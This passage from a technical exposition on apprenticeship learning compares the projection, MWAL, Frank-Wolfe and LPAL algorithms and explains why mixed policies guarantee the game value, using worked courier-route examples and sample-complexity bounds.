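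The list can be long, but the designer doesn't have to inspect all of it. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of a set of points in k-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. For example, suppose that speed is the only feature and that three policies have speeds 0, 0.4 and 1. A mixture that draws them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 has an average speed of 0.4. A mixture that draws only the slowest and the fastest, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, has the same average.

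The general argument removes one policy at a time. With more than k + 1 policies, one can always shift probability among them without changing the total or any of the k feature averages, because there are more probabilities than conditions. Continuing the shift until some policy's probability reaches 0 removes that policy, and repeating the process leaves k + 1. The reduced mixture has the same feature expectations and therefore the same guarantee. By the averaging argument, one of its k + 1 policies meets the bound under the true reward.

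How much this saves depends on the task. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulation had 15 features and ran for 30 iterations, so the bound is 16 policies out of about 30. Their gridworld had 64 features, so the bound is 65, which is more policies than a run of 30 iterations produces.

A designer who inspects the policies on the list and correctly picks the best one does at least as well as the mixed policy, and often better, because the best policy is worth at least as much as the average. With weights (0.7, 0.3), choosing route A gives 0.7, while the even mixture gives 0.5 in expectation.

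But the designer now has to watch the policies for a while and rank them by expected discounted reward. People who can't write down reward weights may well recognise good driving when they see it, as apprenticeship learning assumes, but they are less likely to notice a collision that happens once in several hours. The guarantee also no longer covers the policy the designer picks. If the customer cares only about quietness and the designer picks route A, the courier's policy has a value of 0, while the expert's policy of always taking C has a value of 0.4.

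### What the 2004 experiments scored

In their driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations on each of five driving styles, then selected a single policy for each style by inspecting the results. They had never specified a true reward for these styles, so they evaluated the learner by comparing its feature expectations with the demonstrator's.

For the careful style, the selected policy spent 60% of its time in the right lane, as the demonstrator did, and 9% in the left lane, compared with the demonstrator's 13%. The match was looser when the demonstrator tried to hit other cars. The learner's collision entry was 0.133, against 0.117 for the demonstrator, but it spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47%. Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm had reproduced every style qualitatively, and the figures support that. But under a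 reward that counted only time in the middle lane, the selected policy would have earned 0.15 less per step than the demonstrator. They don't report the feature expectations of the corresponding mixture, so it is unclear how much of this gap the mixture would have closed.

The gridworld experiments did have a true reward. The grid had 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions carried a positive reward, and each move had a 30% chance of failing and going in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng varied the number of demonstrations and plotted the learner's performance as a fraction of the expert's. They measured the learner's performance by the value of the best policy in the set the algorithm returned.

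Picking the best policy in the mixture requires the true reward, which the experimenters had but the learner doesn't. That policy is never worse than the mixture, so the plotted scores are an upper limit on what the mixed policy would have earned. The three simpler methods in the plot, which copied the expert's actions in various ways, each produced only one policy, so their scores didn't benefit from this selection. Abbeel and Ng's finding that their method needs far fewer demonstrations than the others may well hold for the mixture too, but this plot doesn't establish it.

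A separate gridworld plot shows how close a mixture of the policies found so far could come to the expert's feature expectations. The distance shrinks over 30 iterations, which confirms that the optimization converges, but the plot doesn't involve running the mixed policy or scoring it on the true reward. The 2004 driving results came from a single policy that people had chosen, and the gridworld scores came from a single policy chosen with knowledge of the reward.

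### When one deterministic policy is enough

A deterministic policy π attains the game value exactly when there is an allowed reward w with two properties:

- π is optimal under w.
- No other allowed reward gives π a smaller margin over the expert.

If such a w exists, no policy has a larger margin than π under w, so no policy can guarantee more than π does. The converse follows from the minimax theorem, because the adversary can choose weights under which every policy has a margin of at most v*. A policy that guarantees v* must have a margin of exactly v* under those weights, so it is optimal under them, and they are also its worst case.

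Route C fails this test because no allowed reward makes it optimal. Route A is optimal when speed has the larger weight, but it also fails, because its worst case is a reward that counts only quietness, and B is better under that reward. If route C scored 0.6 on both features instead of 0.4, it would pass, and randomizing would gain nothing. It would be worth 0.6 under equal weights, more than A or B, and its margin over the coin-flipping expert would be 0.1 under every allowed reward.

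In the simplest case, with a single feature of known sign, one policy is enough because the game reduces to ordinary planning. Now suppose the sign is unknown. Speed is the only feature, the available routes have speeds 0 and 1, and the expert flips a coin to choose between them. Since the customer may either like or dislike speed, each route is 0.5 worse than the expert under one of the two possibilities, so only an even mixture of the routes matches the expert under both.

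A dominating policy, one that is at least as good as every other policy on every feature of known sign, is also enough, because it is optimal for all allowed rewards, including its own worst case. Domination is a strong requirement because it means the task involves no trade-off. A designer who could rely on it would have little need for an expert.

The third case is a deterministic expert who is optimal for at least one allowed reward. The game value is then 0, and copying the expert attains it. The fast driver in Syed and Schapire's simulator is an example, because no one can drive faster. With unknown signs the game value is always 0, so an exact copy of any deterministic expert attains it, however bad the expert is.

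Copying the expert exactly requires more information than these methods usually have. Abbeel and Ng, like Syed and Schapire, describe a demonstration as a sequence of states, without the expert's actions, and use it only to estimate k averages. Even when the actions are available, the learner has to know what the expert would do in every state the learner may reach. In the 2004 gridworld, one of the simpler methods repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and acted at random elsewhere. On a grid of 16,384 squares, it needed far more demonstrations than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to approach the expert's performance.

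### Searching for the best deterministic policy

A designer who insists on a deterministic policy can still look for the one with the largest worst-case margin. This is a constrained MDP problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines a constrained MDP as one with several reward functions, where the policy maximizes one and the others restrict which policies are allowed. To check whether a margin m is possible, the designer treats each feature as a reward function and requires the policy's total on it to be at least the expert's total plus m.

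*Markov decision processes with multiple objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) showed that, for discounted rewards, one can decide in polynomial time whether some policy reaches a given list of totals if the policy may randomize. For deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, the paper showed that the same question is NP-complete. A proposed answer is then easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

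A variant of the courier's task shows the source of the difficulty. Each job now starts in one of four districts, with probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25. Each district has a fast road with features (1, 0) and a quiet road with features (0, 1). The expert takes the fast road with probability 0.4 in every district, so μ_E = (0.4, 0.6).

Any policy's two feature totals add up to 1, so a learner that does no worse than the expert on either feature must go fast with probability exactly 0.4. A deterministic policy can only choose the districts in which it goes fast. The districts have probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25, so some of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 would have to add up to 10, and no selection does. The closest sums are 9 and 11, which give a worst-case margin of −0.04. If the expert went fast with probability 0.48, the sum would have to be 12, and a deterministic policy could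 match the expert exactly by going fast in the districts with probabilities 3/25 and 9/25.

The subset sum problem, deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given target, is NP-complete. Delgrange and colleagues use a construction based on this kind of problem to prove that finding a deterministic policy is just as hard, even with only two objectives. A randomizing learner avoids this problem by drawing "always fast" with probability 0.4 and "always quiet" with probability 0.6.

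The hardness applies to finding the exact optimum, and an approximate solution may be only slightly worse. In the district example, suppose the courier adds districts to the fast list one at a time. The probability of going fast rises from 0 to 1 in steps no larger than the probability of the most common district, so at some point it is within half a step of the target. With a thousand equally likely districts, a deterministic courier can always get within 0.0005 of the expert's probability of going fast. Randomness in the environment mostly replaces the lottery used before. Deterministic policies lose most when a few decisions determine most of the outcome, as in the single delivery.

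Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, used a different argument to show that finding an optimal deterministic policy for a discounted problem with constraints is NP-hard. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every node exactly once, and deciding whether a network has one is NP-complete. Feinberg showed that this decision problem is a special case of finding such a policy.

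In a network of n towns, a deterministic policy picks one road out of each town. If the traveller first returns to the starting town after m steps, they return every m steps after that, so the town's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of visits, is 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ). If a constraint sets this number to 1/(1 − γⁿ), the only deterministic policies that satisfy it are those that first return after n steps, having visited all n towns. A stochastic policy may satisfy it without such a tour, for instance by mixing short loops with trips that never return.

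Petrik and colleagues also prove an NP-hardness result, but their problem is hard even when the policy may randomize, because with uncertain transitions it is already hard to find the adversary's best reply to one fixed policy. When the adversary instead picks the reward weights and the signs are known, its best reply is to choose the feature with the smallest margin.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and practical solvers often do better. In *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, Dolgov and Durfee (2005) turned the search into a mixed integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers, so that they could require exactly one action in each state. They report that earlier methods for constrained MDPs could find only randomized policies. Delgrange and colleagues later used the same type of program on 13 benchmark problems. Some had tens of thousands of states,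 and the number of deterministic policies often exceeded 10 to the power of 10,000, yet the solver could approximate the best trade-offs among them.

The search becomes easy again if the designer accepts a little randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* that a solvable problem with M constraints has an optimal stochastic policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In the game with known signs, the designer can maximize the total on one feature while requiring a margin of at least v* on each of the other k − 1. The resulting policy attains v* on every feature and uses at most k − 1 extra actions. With the three features of the 2007 driving simulator, the car would have to randomize in at most two states.

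## How algorithms build the mixture

A realistic MDP has too many deterministic policies to list, so the algorithms for these games find the ones they need one at a time. Abbeel and Ng's projection method and Syed and Schapire's multiplicative-weights algorithm both repeatedly choose reward weights, use a planner to find a deterministic best response to them, and compute that policy's feature expectations. Planning and evaluation take almost all the time, and that time depends on the size of the MDP rather than the number of policies. The methods differ in how they choose the next weights and set the mixture's probabilities.

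### The projection method

The projection method keeps a running mixture, whose feature expectations are μ̄, and moves it towards the expert's μ_E. It starts from an arbitrary policy. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Set the reward weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. A feature gets a positive weight if the mixture has less of it than the expert, and a negative weight if it has more.
2. Ask the planner for a policy π that is optimal under w.
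3. Find the point closest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ to μ(π). It lies a fraction α of the way along, where α = (μ(π) − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ(π) − μ̄‖².
4. Give π the probability α and multiply every earlier policy's probability by 1 − α.

The method stops when μ̄ is within ε of μ_E. Abbeel and Ng computed the probabilities only at the end, with a separate optimization over all the policies found. Zahavy and colleagues added step 4, which makes that optimization unnecessary. They note that an estimate of μ_E from a limited number of demonstrations can lie outside the polytope, in which case one has to cap α at 1.

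The courier's three routes have feature expectations (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C. The expert flips a coin between A and B, so the expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.5). If the method starts with route A, the first weights are (−0.5, 0.5) and the planner returns route B. The point on the line from A to B closest to the expert is the midpoint, so α = 1/2 and the mixture matches the expert exactly after two policies.

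If the expert always takes route C, the first iteration again leads to a mixture at (0.5, 0.5). This mixture has more speed and quietness than the expert, so the next weights are (−0.1, −0.1). Route C is optimal under these weights, α is 1, and all the probability moves to route C. Because the method allows weights of either sign, it ends up copying the expert instead of keeping a mixture that is better by 0.1 on both features.

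Abbeel and Ng also proposed a max-margin version. It picks the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. The same calculation trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. The projection method doesn't need a support vector machine solver, and it converged slightly faster in their gridworld.

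### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Syed and Schapire named their algorithm MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. They adapted it from a method that Freund and Schapire had published in 1999 for repeated games with very large matrices. The designer fixes the number of rounds T in advance. The adversary keeps a raw weight W(i) for each of the k features, starting at 1. Each round then goes as follows:

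1. Divide the raw weights by their sum to get the reward weights w.
2. Ask the planner for a policy π that is optimal under w.
3. Rescale the policy's margin over the expert on each feature to a number between 0 and 1: g(i) = [(1 − γ)(μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(π_E)) + 2] / 4.
4. Multiply W(i) by β^g(i), where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).

Since β is less than 1, a feature on which the policy did well loses more weight than one on which it did badly. The next reward therefore puts more emphasis on the features on which the last policy did badly. After T rounds, the algorithm returns the mixed policy that draws each round's policy with probability 1/T, so a policy that the planner returned in 30 of 100 rounds has probability 0.3.

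For the courier with the coin-flipping expert, γ = 0 and k = 2. With T = 10, β is about 0.729. In the first round the weights are even, so routes A and B tie. Suppose the planner picks A. Its margins are 0.5 on speed and −0.5 on quietness, which rescale to 0.625 and 0.375. The raw weights become 0.729^0.625 ≈ 0.821 and 0.729^0.375 ≈ 0.888, so the new reward weights are (0.480, 0.520). Under these weights, route B is worth 0.520 and route A 0.480, so the planner picks B. B's margins are the reverse of A's, so after the second round both raw weights have shrunk by the same total factor and the reward weights are even again.

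| Round | Weights on speed and quietness | Route returned | Worst-case margin of that route | Worst-case margin of the mixture so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.480, 0.520 | B | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.500, 0.500 | A | −0.5 | −0.167 |
| 4 | 0.480, 0.520 | B | −0.5 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 0.500, 0.500 | A | −0.5 | −0.056 |
| 10 | 0.480, 0.520 | B | −0.5 | 0 |

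Every route the planner returns, from the first round to the last, has a worst-case margin of −0.5. The uniform mixture of the ten routes has a worst-case margin of 0, which is the game value.

The routes alternate because the planner returns only corners of the triangle, while the learner needs the midpoint of an edge. At even weights, routes A and B score equally, and any tilt makes one of them strictly better. Whichever route the planner returns, the update shifts weight to the feature on which that route scores lower, which reverses the tilt. Smaller updates keep the weights closer to even but don't stop the alternation. With T = 1,000, β is about 0.964 and the weights move only as far as (0.498, 0.502), yet the planner still switches routes every round. Running the algorithm longer therefore doesn't help if only the final policy is kept. Linear programming and last-iterate methods avoid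 the averaging.

### Why the average secures the game value

Write dₜ = μ(πₜ) − μ_E for the margins of the policy from round t. The guarantee takes three lines:

(1/T) Σₜ wₜ·dₜ ≥ v*

(1/T) Σₜ wₜ·dₜ = min over w of (1/T) Σₜ w·dₜ + R/T

min over w of w·[μ(ψ) − μ_E] ≥ v* − R/T

The first line holds because each πₜ is a best response to wₜ, and by the minimax theorem a best response to any allowed weights has a margin of at least v*. The second line defines R, the adversary's regret. The adversary tries to minimize the learner's margins, so its regret is the amount by which the margins under its chosen weights exceed those under the best fixed weights in hindsight. The third line combines the first two. Since ψ draws each round's policy with probability 1/T, its margins are the average of the dₜ.

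The uniform mixture's worst-case margin is therefore at least v* minus the average regret. The proof requires only that each policy be a best response in its own round. In the courier's ten rounds, the learner's margin under the current weights was 0 in odd rounds and 0.020 in even rounds, for an average of 0.010. The best fixed weights would have held that average to 0, so the average regret is 0.010. The proof therefore guarantees a worst-case margin of at least −0.010, and the mixture attains 0.

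It remains to show that the multiplicative update keeps regret small. Call wₜ·gₜ the adversary's cost in round t, where gₜ holds the rescaled margins. For any g between 0 and 1, β^g ≤ 1 − (1 − β)g. The update in round t therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − (1 − β)wₜ·gₜ of the total raw weight, so high costs shrink the total quickly. But the total starts at k and can't fall below the raw weight of any one feature, which is β raised to the sum of that feature's rescaled margins. Taking logarithms gives, for every feature i,

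(1 − β) Σₜ wₜ·gₜ ≤ ln k + ln(1/β) Σₜ gₜ(i).

When β is close to 1, the factors 1 − β and ln(1/β) are nearly equal, so the adversary's total loss is at most about that of the best single feature plus ln k/(1 − β). No fixed weights give a lower loss than the best single feature, so the regret is at most about this extra term. Moving β closer to 1 makes the two factors more nearly equal but increases ln k/(1 − β). Syed and Schapire's choice of β balances these effects, and the average regret shrinks in proportion to √(ln k / T). Undoing the rescaling of the margins multiplies the regret by 1/(1 − γ) and a constant.

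### How many policies and how many demonstrations

Syed and Schapire's theorem states that V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) ln(2k/δ).

Here ε′ is one third of what remains of the tolerance ε after subtracting the approximation errors, such as those of the planner and the features. For k = 10 features, ε′(1 − γ) = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires T ≥ 4,145 policies and m ≥ 4,794 demonstrations. With no approximation errors, the tolerance is then 0.15 per time step, for rewards from −1 to 1. Halving the tolerance quadruples both numbers.

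Abbeel and Ng's bounds depend on the tolerance in the same way but grow much faster with the number of features. The table's values are calculated from the formulas in their proofs, using the same total tolerance and the same δ.

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, projection method | about 13,300 | about 2.15 million |
| Policies, MWAL | 4,145 | 12,434 |
| Demonstrations, projection method | 5,326 | about 942,000 |
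| Demonstrations, MWAL | 4,794 | 8,478 |

Part of the difference is that the projection method has to make the straight-line distance to μ_E small, which combines the gaps in all the features, while MWAL only has to get the worst feature nearly right. The difference in the number of demonstrations may come only from the proofs. Syed and Schapire wrote, after corresponding with Abbeel, that they believe their smaller number of demonstrations also applies to the projection method.

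These bounds are pessimistic. For the courier's ten rounds, the theorem guarantees a worst-case margin of at least about −1.68, even though no route can have a margin below −0.5. The run attained the game value exactly.

A good mixture may also need far fewer policies than the bound on T. With ten features, some mixture of k + 1 = 11 policies has the same feature expectations as the mixture of 4,145. The larger number is how many rounds the algorithm takes to find the right proportions, and the same policy can recur across rounds, as it did for the courier, whose ten rounds produced only two distinct routes.

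### A faster way to reach the expert

Zahavy and colleagues recognized the projection method as a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956. That algorithm minimizes a convex function over a convex set on which linear functions are easy to minimize. Here the set is the feature expectations polytope, and the function is half the squared distance to μ_E. Minimizing a linear function over the polytope means planning for a known reward. Despite its name, the projection method never projects onto the polytope, which would require knowing all its corners.

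Known results about Frank-Wolfe then apply directly, including a bound of order k/((1 − γ)ε)² on the number of iterations, which improves on Abbeel and Ng's bound by a logarithmic factor. They also explain when the method is slow. Suppose the expert flips the coin and the method starts with route C, about 0.14 from the expert. The first iteration adds route A with probability 0.038 and the second adds route B with probability 0.069, so route C still has a probability of about 0.90. The method can reduce that probability only by adding more of A and B. Each step towards A overshoots sideways and the next step towards B corrects it, so the steps become shorter as the mixture approaches the expert. After 30 iterations the distance is still about 0.06, and getting within 0.01 takes about 1,240 iterations.

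An away step avoids this slow progress by directly reducing the probability of a bad policy. At each iteration, the modified algorithm compares the usual step towards the planner's new policy with a step away from the worst policy in the current mixture, and takes whichever decreases the distance more steeply. In the courier example, the first 50 or so iterations are unchanged. An away step then removes nearly all of route C's remaining probability, and the distance drops below 0.001 within two iterations.

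With away steps, the number of iterations grows only with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², a behaviour called linear convergence. Zahavy and colleagues show that the squared distance falls at least as fast as exp(−ρt), where t is the iteration and

ρ = (1 − γ)²F²/(8k).

F is the facial distance of the polytope, the smallest gap between one of its faces and the convex hull of the corners outside that face. For the courier's triangle, F is the distance from route C to the opposite edge, about 0.14, and ρ is 0.00125. The bound therefore guarantees only that the squared distance halves every 555 iterations, far slower than in the actual run. In a large MDP the facial distance could be tiny, and Zahavy and colleagues left open how to bound it from the MDP's parameters.

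Tests of both versions on a 5 × 5 gridworld and a small driving simulator, with ten runs of each, showed a clear advantage for away steps. MWAL's proof can't give a similar rate, because average regret against an arbitrary opponent can't shrink faster than 1/√T. But the comparison with MWAL is not entirely even, because the Frank-Wolfe algorithms only match the expert.

### Reward sets with too many corners

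MWAL can keep one weight per feature because its set of allowed rewards has only k corners, each a reward that depends on a single feature. In Huang and colleagues' game, the adversary chooses among all rewards under which the expert is nearly optimal, and that set can have exponentially many corners. A multiplicative-weights algorithm would need a weight for every corner, so even one round would take exponential time.

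Huang and colleagues instead use follow-the-perturbed-leader. In every round, each player adds up the opponent's past moves, adds random noise, and plays whatever does best against the total. The learner sums the past reward weights, adds a random number to each entry, and gives the result to the planner as a reward. The adversary sums the past feature expectations, adds noise, and picks the consistent reward that gives the result the lowest value. Neither player needs a list of corners, since each only optimizes a linear function over its own set. The output is again the uniform mixture of the T policies.

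Without the noise, a tiny change in the totals could reverse a player's choice in every round, and an opponent could exploit this. The noise ranges from 0 to k√T, which is 1,000 for 10 features and 10,000 rounds. A single round changes each of the learner's totals by at most 1, so it rarely changes the choice.

After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the mixture's worst-case reward is within k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T of the best possible. This bound shrinks with T at the same rate as MWAL's, but the factor k² means that many rounds are needed. With 10 features and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 takes about 1.9 million rounds, on rewards that can range from −10 to 10. Each round also searches over the consistent rewards, which requires many calls to the planner. Huang and colleagues also give an exact polynomial-time algorithm based on the ellipsoid method, but consider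 it computationally demanding in practice.

### Learning without a complete model

So far, the planner has been given the probability of every transition. Syed and Schapire sketch a version of MWAL that estimates these probabilities from the expert's demonstrations. It uses the estimates only for state-action pairs that the expert visited often. In the learner's model, every other pair leads to a dead state, so planning favors policies that stay where the expert has been. With enough demonstrations, this adds only an error of order ε to the guarantee. But the required number of demonstrations contains the term |S|³|A|/(8ε³), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, that term alone is 500 million.

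Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, still assume known transition probabilities but drop discounting, so a policy's value is its long-run average reward per step. Estimating the expert's averages normally requires knowing the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process. They avoid this requirement by simulating the expert from every state at once, starting further and further in the past until all the runs have merged by the present. The merged run's final state is an exact sample of the expert's long-run behaviour. With 10 features, a tolerance of 0.15 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm in their theorem uses 14,737 policies and 4,794 samples. Each sample is a single state instead of a whole demonstration, but obtaining it can take many queries to the expert.

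A second variant requires the expert to be available throughout the run. In each round, the algorithm obtains two continuations from the same state. One follows the expert from the start, and the other takes the learner's action first and then follows the expert. The difference between their feature totals, added up until the two continuations meet, is an unbiased estimate of the learner's margins.

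More recent algorithms also drop the planner. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour explain in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the learner can make a small improvement to its policy in each round instead of computing a best response. The first line of the proof then holds only up to the learner's average regret, so the final error is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. They cite two such algorithms that explore the environment as they learn, one by Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2022) for MDPs small enough to store as a table, and one by Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) for larger MDPs with a linear structure. In both, the learner's average regret over K rounds shrinks like 1/√K, the same rate as MWAL's.

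### Learning a reward and learning a policy

In inverse reinforcement learning, the goal is to find a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. In the game, this means finding weights w under which no policy beats the expert by much more than v*. In apprenticeship learning, the goal is to find a policy that beats the expert by nearly v* under every allowed w. A run of MWAL solves both problems, the first with the average of its weights and the second with the average of its policies.

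Solving the first problem does not necessarily solve the second. Over the courier's ten rounds, the weights average (0.490, 0.510). With these average weights, no route beats the coin-flipping expert by more than 0.010, so the learned reward explains the expert's behavior almost perfectly. But a planner given this reward returns route B, whose worst-case margin is −0.5.

Much current work closes this gap by rewarding randomness. It adds a bonus to the reward equal to τ times the entropy of the policy's action choices, where entropy measures randomness and τ is called the temperature. Every reward then has a single optimal policy, which is stochastic. The courier's optimal policy chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(value/τ). With weights of exactly (0.5, 0.5) and τ = 0.1, routes A and B each have probability 0.42 and route C has 0.16, for a worst-case margin of −0.016.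 Lowering τ to 0.02 nearly eliminates route C and brings the margin to −0.0003. But a low temperature magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. With the slightly wrong weights (0.490, 0.510), the worst-case margin is about −0.06 at τ = 0.1 and −0.23 at τ = 0.02.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that in this setting, with a fixed temperature, linear rewards and tasks of finite length, the squared error of the learned weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. So does the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less accurately the learned policy reproduces the distribution of the expert's runs than the best policy the reward class can produce. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank more slowly, like 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that in deterministic environments, when some reward in the class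 explains the expert exactly, no method can improve on their rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

The demonstration bounds for mixed policies remain relevant despite these results. If a squared error shrinks like 1/n, the error itself shrinks like 1/√n. Apprenticeship learning bounds the gap in expected reward between expert and learner under any reward in the class, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's own bound on that gap still shrinks at the usual 1/√n. Their bound improves on Syed and Schapire's in one respect. Its 1/√n term is proportional to how much the expert's feature totals vary between demonstrations, so a very consistent expert needs to give fewer of them.

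The gap bound also contains a term proportional to the temperature, because the entropy bonus pulls the learner away from the expert. To keep the 1/√n rate, the designer has to lower the temperature as the number of demonstrations grows, or set it to zero, which brings back the original game and its lotteries. The fast rates assume a fixed temperature. They directly help a designer who wants to recover the reward, perhaps to use it in a new environment, but are much less useful to one who only wants to do as well as the expert in the same environment. The paper contains no experiments, and it leaves open whether any algorithm with an entropy bonus can be both statistically optimal and fast to compute when the environment is random.

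## Running the mixture, or replacing it with one stochastic policy

To run a mixed policy, a program has to store every policy it might draw. With 10 features and the tolerance from the earlier example, the multiplicative-weights algorithm MWAL returns 4,145 policies. On a grid of 64 by 64 squares, each policy is a list of 4,096 actions, so the mixture takes up to 17 million entries. One stochastic policy with four actions per square takes 16,384 entries.

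By Carathéodory's theorem, 11 policies would be enough, but finding them takes another calculation. Anyone checking what the system does in a given state would still have to look up 11 answers. Syed and colleagues prefer a single policy because it is simpler to describe and its behaviour is more intuitive. Their conversion theorem turns any mixed policy into one stochastic policy with the same expected reward.

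### Averaging visits instead of actions

Merging several policies by averaging their action probabilities in each state can greatly change the behaviour. Suppose every run starts in state s0, where a policy can stop or go on to state s1. Policy 1 goes on and plays action a in s1. Policy 2 stops in s0, but would play b in s1. The mixed policy draws each with probability 1/2.

Only policy 1 reaches s1, so the mixture always plays a there. Averaging the action probabilities gives a policy that reaches s1 half the time and then plays a only half the time. If a is worth 1, b is worth −1 and γ is 0.9, the mixture's value is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the averaged policy's value is 0. Redrawing the policy at every step is a mistake for the same reason, since it also gives the averaged policy.

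A single stochastic policy can replace the mixture. To construct it, we average the occupancy measures of the mixture's policies, which are the expected discounted visits to each state-action pair, and then rescale within each state so that the action probabilities add up to one.

| | s0, go on | s0, stop | s1, a | s1, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits under policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Visits under policy 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
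| Average visits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Converted policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged action probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In general, let the mixed policy ψ draw policy πⱼ with probability ψ(j), and let xⱼ be the occupancy measure of πⱼ. The converted policy π̂ is

x̂(s,a) = Σⱼ ψ(j) xⱼ(s,a) and π̂(a|s) = x̂(s,a) / Σ_b x̂(s,b),

where b runs over all the actions. Each policy therefore influences the action in a state in proportion to how often the mixture visits that state by following it. Policy 2 never visits s1, so its choice of b there counts for nothing. If the mixture never visits a state at all, the formula divides zero by zero, and the designer can pick any action.

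### Why the value stays the same

The proof rests on the Bellman flow constraints, which express that a process can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. Let α(s) be the probability of starting in s, and P(s|s′,a′) the probability of moving to s after action a′ in s′. Every occupancy measure x is nonnegative and satisfies, for each state s,

Σ_a x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′).

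The argument then has four steps:

1. Each xⱼ satisfies these equations. They are linear and the probabilities ψ(j) sum to one, so the average x̂ satisfies them too.
2. By the definition of π̂, x̂(s,a) is π̂(a|s) times the total visits to s. Replacing that total with the right-hand side of the flow constraint gives x̂(s,a) = π̂(a|s)[α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x̂(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′)]. The occupancy measure of π̂ satisfies the same equation.
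3. The equation has only one solution. If it had two, their difference d would satisfy d(s,a) = π̂(a|s) γ Σ_{s′,a′} d(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′). Taking absolute values and summing over all pairs gives Σ|d| ≤ γ Σ|d|. Since γ is less than 1, d must be 0 everywhere.
4. So x̂ is the occupancy measure of π̂, and V(π̂) = Σ R(s,a) x̂(s,a) = Σⱼ ψ(j) V(πⱼ) = V(ψ).

Syed and colleagues prove step 3 with a standard fact about matrices, and they credit an equivalent result to a 2002 handbook on MDPs. Step 4 works for any reward that depends only on the current state and action. The converted policy therefore has the same feature expectations as the mixture and keeps the mixture's guarantee, although the total rewards of individual runs may be spread differently around the same average.

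The mixture and the converted policy can earn different rewards when the reward depends on the history. Suppose a courier delivers every day and the mixture draws "always route A" or "always route B" once, at the start. The converted policy flips a coin each morning. A customer who wants the same route every day is always satisfied with the mixture but not with the converted policy. The difference disappears if the state records yesterday's route. The mixture then reaches the state "yesterday A" only by following "always A", so the converted policy flips a coin on the first day and keeps to the route it picks.

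### Solving the game in one step

The conversion applies to the output of any algorithm, including Abbeel and Ng's, as long as one can compute the occupancy measures. Syed and colleagues built it into MWAL by using a linear program as the planner. In each round, their version, MWAL-Dual, finds the visits x(s,a) that maximise the reward Σ R(s,a) x(s,a) subject to the flow constraints. The solution is itself an occupancy measure, so the algorithm only has to keep a running sum of these measures, whose size doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

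Once the visits are the unknowns, the rounds become unnecessary. Syed and colleagues' second algorithm, LPAL, solves the whole game as one linear program. With features φᵢ and the expert's feature expectations μᵢ(π_E), it chooses x and a number B to

maximise B

subject to B ≤ Σ_{s,a} φᵢ(s,a) x(s,a) − μᵢ(π_E) for every feature i,

together with the flow constraints and x(s,a) ≥ 0. The inequalities make B at most the smallest margin over the expert on any feature. Since every x that satisfies the flow constraints belongs to some stochastic policy, the largest possible B is the game value v*. Dividing each x(s,a) by its state's total then gives the policy. If the estimates of μᵢ(π_E) are off by at most ε, the policy's margin is at least v* − 2ε.

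For the courier with one delivery and an expert who always takes route C, the unknowns are the probabilities a, b and c of the three routes. The program maximises B subject to B ≤ a + 0.4c − 0.4, B ≤ b + 0.4c − 0.4 and a + b + c = 1. The solution is a = b = 1/2 and B = 0.1, as before.

### How much randomness the linear program needs

LPAL's policy often randomizes in only a few states. With |S| states and |A| actions, the linear program has |S||A| + 1 unknowns, which are the visits and B. If a linear program of this kind has an optimal solution, at least one optimal solution is a corner of the feasible set, called a basic solution. At a corner in n dimensions, at least n constraints hold with equality.

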